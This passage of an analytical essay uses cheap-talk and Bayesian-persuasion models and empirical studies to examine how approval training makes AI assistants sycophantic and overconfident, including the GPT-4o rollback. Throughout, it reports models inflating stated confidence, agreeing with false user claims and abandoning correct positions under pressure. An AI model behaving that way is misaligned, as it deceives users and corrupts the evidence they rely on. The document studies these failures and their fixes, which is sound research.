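Suppose that each *t* leads to a different claim, so that the tenant can work back from the claim to the truth. An assistant with chance *t* could instead make the claim that goes with a slightly higher chance, *t* + ε. Her reliance would rise by ε, which would reduce its loss by about 2*b*ε. But its claim would rise by *m*′ε, where *m*′ is the slope of *m* against *t*, and this would add about 2*k*(*m* − *t*)*m*′ε to the cost of lying. In equilibrium the two must cancel:

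(*m* − *t*)*m*′ = *b*/*k*

The inflation *m* − *t* is zero for an answer with no chance of being right. It grows with *t* toward *b*/*k*, where the claim *m* rises by as much as the true probability *t* does. With *b* = 0.12 and *k* = 1, an answer with a 50% chance of being right is presented as having a 62% chance, and the tenant, who expects the inflation, acts on 50%.

The assistant still has a reason to lie and accept the penalty, even though she isn't fooled. If it truthfully said "50%", she would assume the number was inflated and infer 38%.

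The claims can't exceed 100%, and Kartik proved that the sender therefore can't reveal every state, however large *k* is. In the equilibria he considers most plausible, senders with a low *t* reveal it through an inflated claim, and senders with a high *t* all make the highest claim. The table applies his conditions to a gap of 0.12.

| Weight on lying, *k* | Claim for a 50% answer | Answers for which the claim is "100%" |
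|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 91% | Those above 56% |
| 1 | 62% | Those above 83% |
| 4 | 53% | Those above 95% |

Even a modest penalty for lying greatly reduces the tenant's average loss. With *k* = 1, her loss is about 0.0004, compared with 0.035 in the best cheap-talk equilibrium. The assistant's average loss, including the penalty, also falls from 0.050 to about 0.027, because the tenant no longer has to guess from two vague messages.

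The row for *k* = 1 also shows that a calculating sender with this lying cost is hard to distinguish from a simple rule of adding *b*, because over most of the scale both would add almost exactly 0.12 to the truth.

Kartik lists three sources for the cost of lying: penalties after random audits, the effort of falsifying information, and people's dislike of lying. During training, a penalty works like an audit. There are no more audits afterwards, but if the penalty has worked, its effect is more like a dislike of lying, because the model seldom produces a false "I'm certain" even when nobody will check. However, training can only penalize falsehoods that someone detects. A developer who checked mathematics answers but never legal ones would have to hope that the restraint carried over to legal questions, such as those about deposits.

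The lying cost in Kartik's model also depends on the gap between the stated probability and the true one, but a developer usually sees only whether the answer was right. A model that honestly states 90% confidence will still be wrong one time in ten, so a crude penalty for confident errors would punish honest claims along with lies. Proper scoring rules address this problem.

The pressure to exaggerate may also differ in training. In Kartik's model, the assistant inflates its claims because the tenant discounts them. If raters take claims at face value, the assistant has no discount to overcome, and exaggeration has to come from the raters' liking for confident answers. Kartik shows that credulous listeners can also restrain a sender. If a fraction *q* of them believe every claim literally, they have much the same effect as a lying cost with *k* = *q*/(1 − *q*), so *k* is 1 when half are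 credulous. An assistant that wanted a credulous tenant to act on 62% would overshoot by claiming 90%. This protection is weak, however, because the assistant's best claim to a credulous tenant is still 12 points too high, and a sender that always wants more reliance has no reason to stop short of 100%.

### Fixing the rule in advance

A penalty changes which message the sender prefers, while commitment removes its freedom to choose a message after seeing the facts. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, worked out what a sender can gain by fixing its rule for choosing messages in advance and showing that rule to the receiver.

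Suppose the assistant is right on only 300 of 1,000 hard questions. The tenant can't tell which, and she will rely on an answer only if its chance of being right is at least 0.5. With no further information, she relies on none of them. If the assistant says "sure" only when it is right, she relies on 300. But its developer wants as much reliance as possible, and can get more by having the assistant say "sure" for all 300 right answers and 300 of the 700 wrong ones. Exactly half of the 600 "sure" answers are then right, so the tenant relies on all of them, even though she knows the rule and these numbers.

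Under this rule, a fully informed user therefore relies on the model's answer 60% of the time, though only 30% of the answers are right. One more "sure" on a wrong answer would mean that fewer than half of the "sure" answers were right, and the user would stop relying on them. Kamenica and Gentzkow used the same numbers for a prosecutor who designs an investigation to persuade a judge. The judge knows that 70% of defendants are innocent and still convicts 60% of all defendants.

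The word "sure" has a likelihood ratio of 7/3 here, so it carries information, but the tenant gains nothing from it. Without it, she would look up all 1,000 answers and be right to do so in 700 cases. With it, she rightly relies on 300 answers, wrongly relies on 300 and rightly looks up 400, so she again makes 700 correct decisions. The developer gets the entire benefit. A tenant who relied on an answer only if it had at least a 0.8 chance of being correct would force a better rule, because the assistant could then say "sure" for only 75 of the wrong answers.

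Without commitment, the scheme fails, as it does for any sender that always gains from being relied on. The assistant would also say "sure" for the other 400 wrong answers, so the tenant would rely on none of its answers.

A model's weights, the numbers set in training, don't change while it talks to the tenant. If the model is a rule, it can't depart from that rule when a particular lie would benefit it. This looks like the commitment Kamenica and Gentzkow assume, but they also assume that the receiver observes the rule, as students and employers can read a school's grading policy. The tenant usually doesn't have the weights, and she couldn't work out the rule from billions of them if she did.

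If she can't see the rule, she won't adjust her reliance when the developer changes it. Raising the share of wrong answers that get "sure" from 3/7 to 1 would then seem to raise reliance from 60% to 100%, but a tenant who suspected this would stop believing the word. Hasani Balyani and colleagues reach the same conclusion. They chose cheap talk over Bayesian persuasion for their benchmark because language models give advice after seeing the relevant input and can't commit to a policy that outsiders have verified.

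According to *The Algorithmic Advantage* (Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen, 2026), ordinary reward training wouldn't find the 3/7 rule anyway. The paper studies a sender that learns by trying messages and keeping those that earn more reward. When the sender tries "sure" on another wrong answer, the receiver doesn't know this is an experiment and responds as usual, so the sender's reward rises. The sender never learns how she would respond if she could see the new rule. It also adjusts its message for each state separately, ignoring that "sure" on a wrong answer makes "sure" less credible on a right one. The paper concludes that such a learner can only implement cheap talk.

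When the tenant reads a reply, then, cheap talk describes her position better than commitment does. Commitment is still useful as an upper limit, because Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that no other form of communication gives the sender a larger gain. In this example, talk alone therefore could not lead an informed tenant to rely on the assistant more than 60% of the time.

*Persuasion via Weak Institutions* covers an intermediate case, in which a central bank sometimes issues its official report and sometimes whatever message a political leader dictates, and the firm reading it can't tell which. Suppose the developer announces that the assistant says "sure" only when it is right, but the tenant thinks this rule is in force with probability *x* and that otherwise the assistant says "sure" every time. She can tolerate "sure" on at most 3/7 of wrong answers, so *x* must be at least 4/7, or about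 57%. Below that, she won't rely on the assistant's "sure", even though the developer has promised perfect honesty.

Users might instead learn the rule from experience. *Designing Inferable Signaling Schemes for Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) considers receivers who can't see a committed rule and must estimate it from past cases. Suppose each user has checked 20 "sure" answers and will rely on the next if at least ten were right. Under the 3/7 rule, 41% of users will by chance have seen fewer than ten right answers, so reliance falls from 60% to 35%. If the assistant instead says "sure" for only one in seven wrong answers, 75% of its "sure" answers are right, fewer than 1% of users see too few right answers to rely on it, and reliance is 40%. A developer whose users keep records therefore has a reason to make its assurances more accurate than the theoretical optimum.

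Counting messages is easier than checking them. *Ex-post Individually Rational Bayesian Persuasion* (2023) summarizes work by Lin and Liu on a sender that commits only to how often it sends each message. In the tenant's case, an outsider could hold the assistant to saying "sure" for 60% of answers without knowing which were right. That would stop the tempting deviation of saying "sure" more often. But a sender whose payoff depends only on total reliance would have no positive reason to prioritize the right answers when saying "sure".

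Evidence can also replace commitment. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) finds that a sender who runs experiments, and may withhold the results, can do as well as a committed one under two conditions. The sender must always be able to run at least one experiment, and the receiver must have a response that the sender likes no better than any outcome of the rule it would have committed to. The tenant would have such a response in refusing to rely on the answer. However, the finding does not apply to a typed "I'm certain", because that is not the result of an experiment.

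### Published statements of intent

Developers publish some guidance on how their models should speak. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which it released in January 2026 and uses in training, says Claude should express neither more nor less confidence than it has. OpenAI's Model Spec, the equivalent document for its models, says the assistant should not be sycophantic.

These documents state what the developer was aiming for. The tenant needs to know the result of the training, which in the example above is the fraction 3/7, and neither document gives such a number. A school can apply its published grading policy directly to each paper, but a developer has to train a model toward its policy and then find out how closely the model follows it. Anthropic says its constitution gives priority to human oversight because current models may have mistaken beliefs or flawed values.

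The documents have some value as evidence. A developer that has publicly called flattery a fault will find it harder to defend flattery as a feature, and outsiders can test the model against the text. Both points might reasonably raise the tenant's *x*, the probability that the announced rule is in force. But a company whose model flattered everyone could publish the same sentences almost as easily, so without tests the documents are close to cheap talk.

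### Senders that learn inside the game

If training rewards act as interests, a learner rewarded with the sender's payoffs from Crawford and Sobel's model should come to behave like that sender. *Cheap Talking Algorithms* (Condorelli and Furlan, 2023) tested this with two very simple programs. The sender keeps a table with an estimated value for each message in each of six states, and the receiver keeps one for each action after each message. Both mostly choose the option with the highest estimate, experiment less over time, and adjust their estimates after each round. Neither program represents the other's incentives.

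Condorelli and Furlan ran 1,000 simulations at each of 101 values of the gap *b*. The programs nearly always settled at or very near an equilibrium, typically within a million rounds, and they conveyed less information as *b* grew. When *b* was between 0.1 and 0.3, they reached the most informative equilibrium or the next best. Above 0.3, they babbled, which is the only equilibrium there in this version of the game. A simple rule shaped by rewards can therefore produce vagueness that looks strategic.

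In one variation, where low states were more common than high ones, the receiver earned a lower payoff than under babbling at some values of *b*, while the sender earned a higher one. Condorelli and Furlan have no convincing explanation for this. A rational receiver could have avoided the loss by ignoring the messages.

Calvano and colleagues replaced the learning receiver with one who always knows the sender's current rule and responds to it perfectly. They proved that babbling can't last when the sender and receiver have the same interests. If the sender happens to use one message slightly more often in a certain state, the receiver's response to that message moves a little toward that state. The message then brings the sender a higher reward in that state, so the sender uses it more. In 1,000 simulations with 21 states that began with babbling, the sender and receiver always obtained at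 least 98% of the possible benefit.

When there was a gap between the two sides' interests, the sender never settled on a rule. It used the same messages for several of the highest states, and for each state below them it kept switching to the message of a state just above. The lowest message fell out of use and the receiver came to treat it as uninformative. The sender then began using it for states near the middle, which started the cycle again. At gaps of 0.1 and 0.2, both sides still did better with this shifting language than they would in the best equilibrium.

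That result depends on the receiver adapting as fast as the sender. Calvano and colleagues conjecture that if she adapted more slowly, the messages would be less informative and might collapse into babbling. The tenant surely does adapt more slowly. A developer can replace the model overnight, and the tenant may not notice for months that "I'm certain" has changed its meaning.

Language models can also learn from such payoffs. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025), one model sends messages to another and earns a reward based on how much they improve the sender's outcome compared with no persuasion. The receiving model stays fixed, so it never learns to discount what it reads. This training rewards whatever persuades that particular reader, whether or not the reader ends up better informed.

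The designer of an interface can instead choose the signaling rule for the user's benefit. Doula and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty is a Strategic Signal in Human–AI Decision Making*, argue that displays of uncertainty should be part of a repeated game in which users learn when to accept an answer and when to verify it. In their pilot study with 180 people, this approach led users to verify answers more often and to accept far fewer wrong answers without checking. Arghal and colleagues point out that the signaling rule in this framework is fixed. The pilot therefore supports having a designer who wants users to check doubtful answers commit to a rule, but it doesn't show what happens when the signal comes from a source that has learned to seek reliance.

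## What approval ratings teach a model to say

The tenant's assistant may lean toward agreement because training rewarded it for answers that raters liked. Firms that pay workers according to a supervisor's opinion face a similar problem, which economists studied long before chatbots existed.

### Why workers agree with the boss

Suppose a firm asks an analyst whether a new product will sell. His research gives the right answer 80% of the time, and his boss's hunch is right 60% of the time. The firm can't observe the truth yet, so it pays him a bonus if his report matches the hunch. If he doesn't know the hunch, he does better by reporting his research honestly than by guessing, because his report will match the hunch 56% of the time (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4), compared with 50% for a coin flip. But if he finds out what the boss thinks, he can repeat it and collect the bonus every time. His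 report is then right only 60% of the time, and the boss learns nothing new from it.

Prendergast's *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993) showed that this incentive to conform arises because the firm needs to motivate its workers to put in effort. A firm may therefore do better to give up incentive pay to keep its workers honest.

An assistant usually knows the user's hunch. The tenant first wrote that her landlord has thirty days, then asked whether that was true. People who rate answers in training often see prompts like hers, which include the user's belief.

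### From a rater's choice to a model's habit

Suppose a rater reads a false claim about deposits and two replies, one that agrees and one that corrects it. With probability *k* she spots the error and prefers the correction. Otherwise she prefers the reply that agrees. If the preferred reply scores 1 and the other scores 0, agreeing scores 1 − *k* on average and correcting scores *k*, so agreeing scores higher whenever *k* is below one half. When the claim is true, she prefers the reply that agrees whether or not she checks.

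The developer then fits a reward model to many such choices. In the usual version, one reply's score minus another's equals the logarithm of the odds that raters prefer the first. The agreeing reply therefore scores ln((1 − *k*)/*k*) more than the correction.

Finally, the developer trains the language model to produce high-scoring replies without moving too far from its original behavior. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyze this step in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. Ideally, training multiplies the original probability of each reply by *e* raised to β times its score, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. β measures how strongly training favors high scores. In the rater example, training multiplies the odds of agreeing with a falsehood by ((1 − *k*)/*k*)^β.

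The table shows the effect on a model that initially agrees with 30% of false claims, with β set to 3 for illustration. It assumes that the trained model agrees with every true claim and that the tenant initially gives her own claim a 0.6 probability of being true.

| Chance that the rater spots the error, *k* | False claims the trained model agrees with | Likelihood ratio of agreement | Tenant's probability after agreement |
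|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 96% | 1.0 | 0.61 |
| 0.4 | 59% | 1.7 | 0.72 |
| 0.5 | 30% | 3.3 | 0.83 |
| 0.6 | 11% | 8.9 | 0.93 |
| 0.8 | 0.7% | 150 | Above 0.99 |

If raters spot 40% of errors, a model trained on their ratings will behave much like the tenant's sycophantic assistant, which agreed with 60% of false claims. If they spot 60%, it will behave roughly like the stricter assistant. The model's agreement carries the least information on subjects the raters couldn't check, which are probably often subjects that users can't check either. For example, a rater in another state may not know the deadline that applies to the tenant's landlord.

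This result is limited when the original model almost never agrees with a particular falsehood, because training has little agreement to amplify. With *k* at 0.4, an initial rate of 1% would rise only to 3%.

The strength of raters' preferences also matters, because a few errors that nearly every rater catches can offset a widespread mild preference for agreement. Shapira and colleagues show that the average reward gap follows the average log-odds of raters' preferences rather than the share of comparisons won. Suppose each pair of replies to a claim contains one that agrees and one that corrects it. In nine out of ten pairs, raters favor the agreeing reply 60 to 40, but in the tenth that reply is blatantly wrong and they reject it 98% of the time. Agreement then wins 54% of all comparisons, yet corrections have a slightly higher average reward.

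### How much raters reward agreement

The best-known early evidence is from Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They took 15,000 pairs of answers that crowdworkers had compared for Anthropic, had GPT-4 describe how the answers in each pair differed on 23 features, and estimated how each feature affected the crowdworkers' choice. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answer they chose. However, no feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points, and the crowdworkers also favored truthful answers.

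The same researchers then tested whether errors that are harder to spot get more reward. They collected 266 misconceptions and graded their difficulty by how plausible Claude 2, an earlier Anthropic model, judged them to be. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored a persuasive agreeing reply above a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. On the hardest misconceptions, it scored the agreeing reply above a correction that explained the error 45% of the time. Crowdworkers without internet access also chose the explained correction less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. This is what the rater example predicts if *k* falls with difficulty. The agreeing replies were unusually strong, though, because the researchers had picked the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts.

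Shapira and colleagues tested more directly whether reward gaps change behavior. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each of a set of questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. The researchers then had a language model write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of replies grew, agreement with the error became more common on the questions where agreeing replies had scored higher on average, and less common on the others.

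A recent reanalysis of human ratings suggests that the raters are not mainly to blame. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, graded how far answers in three datasets validated the user, and separately judged whether the user's claim deserved it. Excluding ties, the more validating answer won 59% of comparisons in Anthropic's crowdworker data and in Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote on models' answers, and 52% in Community Alignment, a dataset with raters from five countries. Much of this preference was for agreement with valid claims.

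For invalid moral or interpersonal claims, raters in Chatbot Arena preferred the more validating answer more often than the less validating one, by 23 percentage points. In Community Alignment, raters preferred the less validating answer slightly more often, by 2 points. The two datasets had different raters, questions and instructions, so the comparison can't isolate the cause of the difference, but evidently not all raters prefer unwarranted agreement.

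Sycophancy could arise even when raters behave reasonably. If most of the claims users make in the training data are true, raters will usually be right to reward agreement. A model trained on their choices could still learn the broader rule that agreeing with the user is rewarded, whether or not the user is right.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was too sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

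A thumbs-up differs from a crowdworker's rating because the person clicking also wrote the prompt. If she holds a false belief, she is unlikely to spot it in the reply, so *k* may be close to zero. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that ratings by a prompt's author generally produce more sycophantic models than ratings by other people. The GPT-4o episode fits this but can't confirm it, because OpenAI changed several things at once.

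The tests before release had the same weakness as the reward, because a test of whether users approve of a model can't reveal that it has become too good at winning approval. OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. The company's other evaluations of behavior also looked good, but none that could block a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway because of the users' response.

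The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the old version of the model, and the process took about 24 hours. In its first public statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback."

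OpenAI did not announce the update in advance because it expected the changes to be subtle. For a few days, the model's "you're right" was weaker evidence than it had been the week before, and users had not been warned. OpenAI later said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process and would treat problems with a model's behavior as grounds for blocking a launch.

### How often current models agree when they shouldn't

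Recent measurements vary widely with the model and the test. Bhattacharjee and colleagues sent 14 models, including Claude 4.6 Opus, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, about 3,300 messages written to invite unwarranted agreement. The best model gave unwarranted agreement in 0.18% of its replies and the worst in 48%. Even if the worst model agreed with every true claim, its agreement would have a likelihood ratio of only about 2.

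The rate also depended on whether the user seemed open to disagreement. Averaged over the models, it was 34% when her message signaled that she was not, and 14% when it signaled that she was. Adding a one-paragraph profile that matched the user raised the average rate by seven percentage points. The increase was 21 points for GPT-4o Mini, but only 0.3 for Claude 4.6 Opus.

Models are more likely to give users unwarranted support in longer conversations. In *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026), a simulated user pressed eight models over five messages each, in 390 scenarios about matters such as work, health and family. A model failed if any of its replies gave unwarranted support. Failure rates included 26% for Grok 4.6, 27% for GPT-6-Astra, 42% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 55% for GLM 5.3 and 64% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. In 94% of the failures, the unwarranted support came after the first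 reply, and the most common fault was abandoning a sound position under pressure alone.

These figures overstate how often ordinary users encounter sycophancy. The researchers wrote two versions of each scenario, and when only one made a DeepSeek model fail, they kept that one. They also counted a conversation as a failure even if only one clause was sycophantic, and about two-thirds of the failures were this mild. The ranking of the models is more useful than the rates.

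Neither study reports how often the models agree with comparable true claims, so the tenant can't calculate a full likelihood ratio from either. But the models differ enough that she would be wrong to give "you're right" the same weight from every assistant.

### Why it pays to sound sure

Approval training can make expressions of certainty less informative in the same way. Suppose a model initially says "I'm certain" with 40% of its right answers and 20% of its wrong ones, a likelihood ratio of 2. If raters like the phrase equally well in both cases, training multiplies the odds that the model says it by the same factor in both. If that factor is 12, the model says it with 89% of right answers and 75% of wrong ones, and the likelihood ratio falls to 1.2.

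In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested whether reward models give higher rewards to answers that state more confidence. They attached random confidence scores to two copies of each answer, from 7 to 10 for one and from 0 to 3 for the other. The reward models consistently gave a higher reward to the copy with the higher score, even when human raters had rejected the answer. Since the copies differed only in this score, the quality of the answer can't explain the difference in reward.

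The researchers also found that, on a set of common-sense questions, models gave a wide range of confidence scores before approval training and mostly high scores after it.

The pattern is different when certainty is expressed in words instead of numbers. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) used a reward model to score short answers about capital cities. Plain statements such as "It's Nouakchott" scored 4.03 on average. Emphatic ones such as "I'm 100% certain it's Nouakchott" scored lower, at 0.82, and hedged ones such as "I'm not sure, maybe it's Nouakchott" scored lowest, at −1.86.

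Human raters showed a much weaker version of the same pattern. In the datasets behind that reward model, they chose hedged answers 9% less often than plain ones and slightly preferred plain answers to emphatic ones. A model trained on their ratings would therefore learn to leave out its doubts more than to announce its certainty. Omitted doubts are harder for a user to notice, because a plain statement such as "The deadline is thirty days" contains no claim of confidence to question.

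Expressions of certainty still carried some information in the models that Zhou and colleagues tested in 2023. When prompted to express confidence, the models were right in 53% of the answers they marked as certain and 32% of those they hedged. The odds of being right were thus about 2.4 times as high for the confident answers, although nearly half of them were wrong.

Pulipaka and colleagues tested eight current models against a set of rules. One rule requires a model to weigh the evidence on both sides fairly and to match its confidence to the strength of that evidence, and the models broke it in 18% of the scenarios on average. That figure includes one-sided reasoning as well as overconfidence, so it can't be compared directly with the older results, but it indicates that the problem persists.

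### Rewarding confidence only in good answers

Leng and colleagues tried two ways of removing the bias toward high confidence scores. The first retrains the reward model on preferred and rejected answers, each shown once with high confidence and once with low. The reward model learns to score the preferred answer higher when it comes with high confidence, and the rejected answer higher when it comes with low confidence.

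The second method leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its scores during training. It removes the stated confidence from an answer, obtains a score *r* for what remains, and compares this with a running average *r̄* of past scores. With stated confidence *s* on a scale from 0 to 1, the reward becomes

*r* + 2(*r* − *r̄*)(*s* − 0.5)

A stated confidence of 0.9 adds 0.8 to the reward if the answer scores one point above average and subtracts 0.8 if it scores one point below.

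The table compares this second method with ordinary approval training for Llama3-8B, a small model that answered without showing its reasoning. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, so lower is better. AUROC measures discrimination, with 0.5 equal to chance.

| Questions | Calibration error, ordinary | Calibration error, adjusted | AUROC, ordinary | AUROC, adjusted |
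|---|---|---|---|---|
| School science (SciQ) | 0.068 | 0.032 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Common sense (CommonsenseQA) | 0.173 | 0.046 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.425 | 0.349 | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| Professional knowledge (MMLU) | 0.408 | 0.332 | 0.49 | 0.53 |

Calibration improved in every row and accuracy changed by less than three percentage points, but discrimination hardly improved. In the paper's other tests, which include a second model and answers with step-by-step reasoning, AUROC stayed mostly between 0.5 and 0.6 under both methods. The adjusted models' stated confidence was closer to their overall accuracy, but it would still have given users little idea which answers to check.

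One reason to expect limited gains is that the formula's adjustment is linear in *s*. If an answer's expected score is even slightly above average, the model earns the most reward by stating full confidence, and if it is slightly below, by stating none, so an intermediate value such as 70% is never the best choice. The method also rewards confidence in answers that the reward model scores highly, even if they are wrong. Rewarding only correctness would fix the second problem but not the first.

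### Restoring information without training contrarians

If agreement is uninformative because raters can't spot errors, better checking should help. To estimate how much, Sharma and colleagues told a model to be sycophantic, generated 4,096 replies to each of the hardest misconceptions, and kept the best reply to each. About 75% of the replies chosen by the Claude 2 reward model were still sycophantic, compared with about 25% of those chosen by an ideal judge that always preferred the truth. The ideal judge still chose some sycophantic replies, presumably because none of the replies to some misconceptions was truthful.

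Developers can also use another AI model as the rater. Shapira and colleagues see their results as support for this, since a model following explicit rules need not inherit human raters' biases. But the rules can introduce their own bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The instructions for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong."

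They then trained a small Llama model on 20 such sets of instructions, and on 20 others that favored the opposite values. Unwarranted agreement averaged 39.9% with the first group and 36.9% with the second. The effect was small even though the researchers had picked the 20 values because they seemed likely to encourage sycophancy. Among 20 randomly chosen values, some produced more unwarranted agreement than their opposites and others produced less.

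Another approach is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the model agrees with a false claim. Shapira and colleagues calculate the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing such agreement. In the rater example, it equals the gap ln((1 − *k*)/*k*), or about 0.41 when *k* is 0.4. The model would then still agree with 30% of false claims, as it did originally, instead of 59%. The penalty does not change agreement with true claims. But to apply it, the developer must know which claims are false, and this will be hardest on the subjects where raters fail.

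Penalizing all agreement would be easier, but it can make objections as uninformative as the sycophantic assistant's praise. If an assistant trained this way objected to 90% of false claims and 80% of true ones, its objection would lower the tenant's probability only from 0.60 to 0.57. Its agreement would be more informative, raising the probability to 0.75, but she would seldom get it.

Some current models lean away from the user's opinion. In *SWAY*, Bhalla and Gligorić (2026) asked six models contested yes-or-no questions and hinted that the user favored one answer. Most models leaned toward the hint. Claude Haiku 4.5 leaned away from strongly worded hints, saying yes about 2.2 times as often when the user favored no as when she favored yes. These questions have no agreed answers, so the test can't show which model was more accurate. But a reply that moves away from the user's opinion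 depends on that opinion just as much as one that moves toward it, and for a reason unrelated to the facts.

In this test, telling the models not to be sycophantic reduced the lean in some but increased it in Llama 4 Scout. A longer prompt made each model consider how it would answer if the user had hinted the opposite. This brought the lean close to zero in most models but made Claude Haiku 4.5 slightly more contrary.

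Pulipaka and colleagues had more success with a prompt that told models to put accuracy first. The failure rate fell from 64% to 7% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and from 27% to 3% for GPT-6-Astra, and no model started rejecting good evidence from the user. In a separate set of scenarios, however, the share in which Gemini ignored or misdescribed the user's feelings rose from 5% to 42%. A prompt that also asked for warmth avoided this increase but reduced Gemini's sycophancy only to 25%. The researchers had tuned that prompt on their own scoring rules, so it may do less well elsewhere.

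Users would also lose a useful clue if a model never changed its answers when challenged. In *TRUTH DECAY*, Liu, Akalin and colleagues (2025) repeatedly challenged several older models' answers to multiple-choice questions. By the fourth challenge, a Claude Haiku model was changing about 50% of the answers that had been wrong at first, but only about 10% of those that had been right. The new answer was often wrong too, and accuracy fell as the challenges continued. If the tenant asks "Are you sure?" and her assistant changes its answer, she has good reason to doubt the first answer but little reason to trust the new one.

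## What the user wants and what the user knows

So far, the tenant has wanted only the truth about her deposit, but people who ask an assistant "Was I right?" may also want something else. A woman who has just argued with her sister may hope mainly to feel better when she asks whether she overreacted. An agreeing reply may give her what she wants, even though such a reply is nearly worthless to the tenant.

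### What a "yes" is worth

Suppose that relying on a correct answer saves the tenant an hour of research, while relying on a wrong one causes her four hours of letters and phone calls. She should rely on an answer only if it has at least a 0.8 probability of being right. The sycophantic assistant's agreement raises the probability of her claim from 0.60 to 0.71, so she will look up the law anyway, and the agreement saves her no time. The stricter assistant's agreement raises the probability to 0.94. Out of 1,000 such claims, it agrees with 588 true ones and 40 false ones, so relying on its agreement saves her 588 − 4 × 40 = 428 hours.

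A user who wants only comfort would count the agreements instead. The sycophantic assistant agrees with her on 828 of 1,000 questions, and the stricter one on 628. If she enjoys every agreement equally, deserved or not, she should choose the sycophantic assistant, whatever its likelihood ratio. This can be sensible when she can no longer act on the answer, for example because she has already signed away her deposit, since she then loses nothing if the answer is wrong.

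Many users want both. For them, the sycophantic assistant offers 200 more agreements, while the stricter one saves 428 hours. They should prefer the sycophantic assistant only if each extra agreement is worth more than about two hours of their time.

A comforting "yes" does harm once the user takes it as evidence. If the tenant trusts the sycophantic assistant's agreement as much as the stricter assistant's deserves, she will rely on all 828 answers. She then saves 588 hours on the true claims and loses 960 on the false ones, leaving her 372 hours worse off than without the assistant.

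Flattery can give only limited comfort to someone who understands it. Suppose the user takes comfort in believing she is probably right, and her comfort rises in proportion to that probability. The probability averages 0.6 over all the replies, whichever assistant she uses. The sycophantic assistant can therefore raise her average comfort only if she enjoys the words themselves or misjudges how strongly they indicate that she is right.

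### How much agreement people choose

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 800 people talk with GPT-4o for eight rounds about a real conflict from their past. The researchers instructed the model to treat the person's behavior as justified in half of the conversations and as unjustified in the other half. People who talked to the approving version rated the quality of its replies 9% higher, their trust in it 8% to 9% higher, and their likelihood of using it again 13% higher. Afterward, they were also 25% more convinced that they had been in the right and 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship.

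These people described the approving model as objective or fair about as often as the others described the disapproving one that way, so they did not seem to regard the approval as mere comfort. When Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) published the work in *Science*, they added an experiment in which 801 people imagined themselves in a conflict and read a reply that supposedly came from either a person or an AI. Approval changed their judgments more when they considered the adviser objective. They trusted the AI less than the person, but its approval affected their judgments just as much.

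The comparison probably exaggerates how much people want flattery, because the alternative was a model that condemned their behavior. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports an experiment that included a neutral option. After short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, 54.6% of 500 people chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They were more likely than the others to say that their choice had understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. People who chose the challenging AI were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice. These reasons suggest that the two groups wanted different things.

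Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One had no special instructions, one was instructed to be mildly sycophantic, one to be strongly sycophantic, and an "objective" one to put accuracy first while remaining respectful. After a simulated user repeatedly pushed for wrong answers, 81.9% of the objective version's final answers were right, compared with 59.6% for the uninstructed version and 8.7% for the strongly sycophantic one.

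Naveed and Fain then had 200 people discuss policy questions, such as whether a four-day workweek should become standard, with one of the four versions. On five-point scales, people rated the objective version 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, and the uninstructed version 4.41 and 4.26. A developer choosing between the two by these ratings would pick the uninstructed version, which was less accurate.

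However, the participants never saw the accuracy test, so they did not knowingly prefer wrong answers. They may also have disliked the objective version's tone rather than its disagreement, since the instructions changed both. Neither sycophantic version scored significantly higher than the uninstructed one, which already agreed with users often.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found a similar limit when people's choices had consequences. Participants talked to one of several chatbots and then said whether they wanted the same one for a later conversation, knowing that the researchers would carry out the choice for some of them. Participants found a deliberately more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary version, and there was weaker evidence that they were less willing to use it again. The researchers suggest that current models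 may already supply about as much validation as users want.

### Why "be brutally honest" is cheap talk

Some users want comfort and others want the truth, but a request to "be brutally honest" doesn't reliably show which a user wants. The user's request is also cheap talk. Typing it doesn't oblige her to welcome criticism, and even someone hoping for praise has a reason to type it, because praise sounds more sincere after a request for honesty. If people made such requests during approval training and then preferred the kinder reply, the model would learn to respond with praise that sounds candid.

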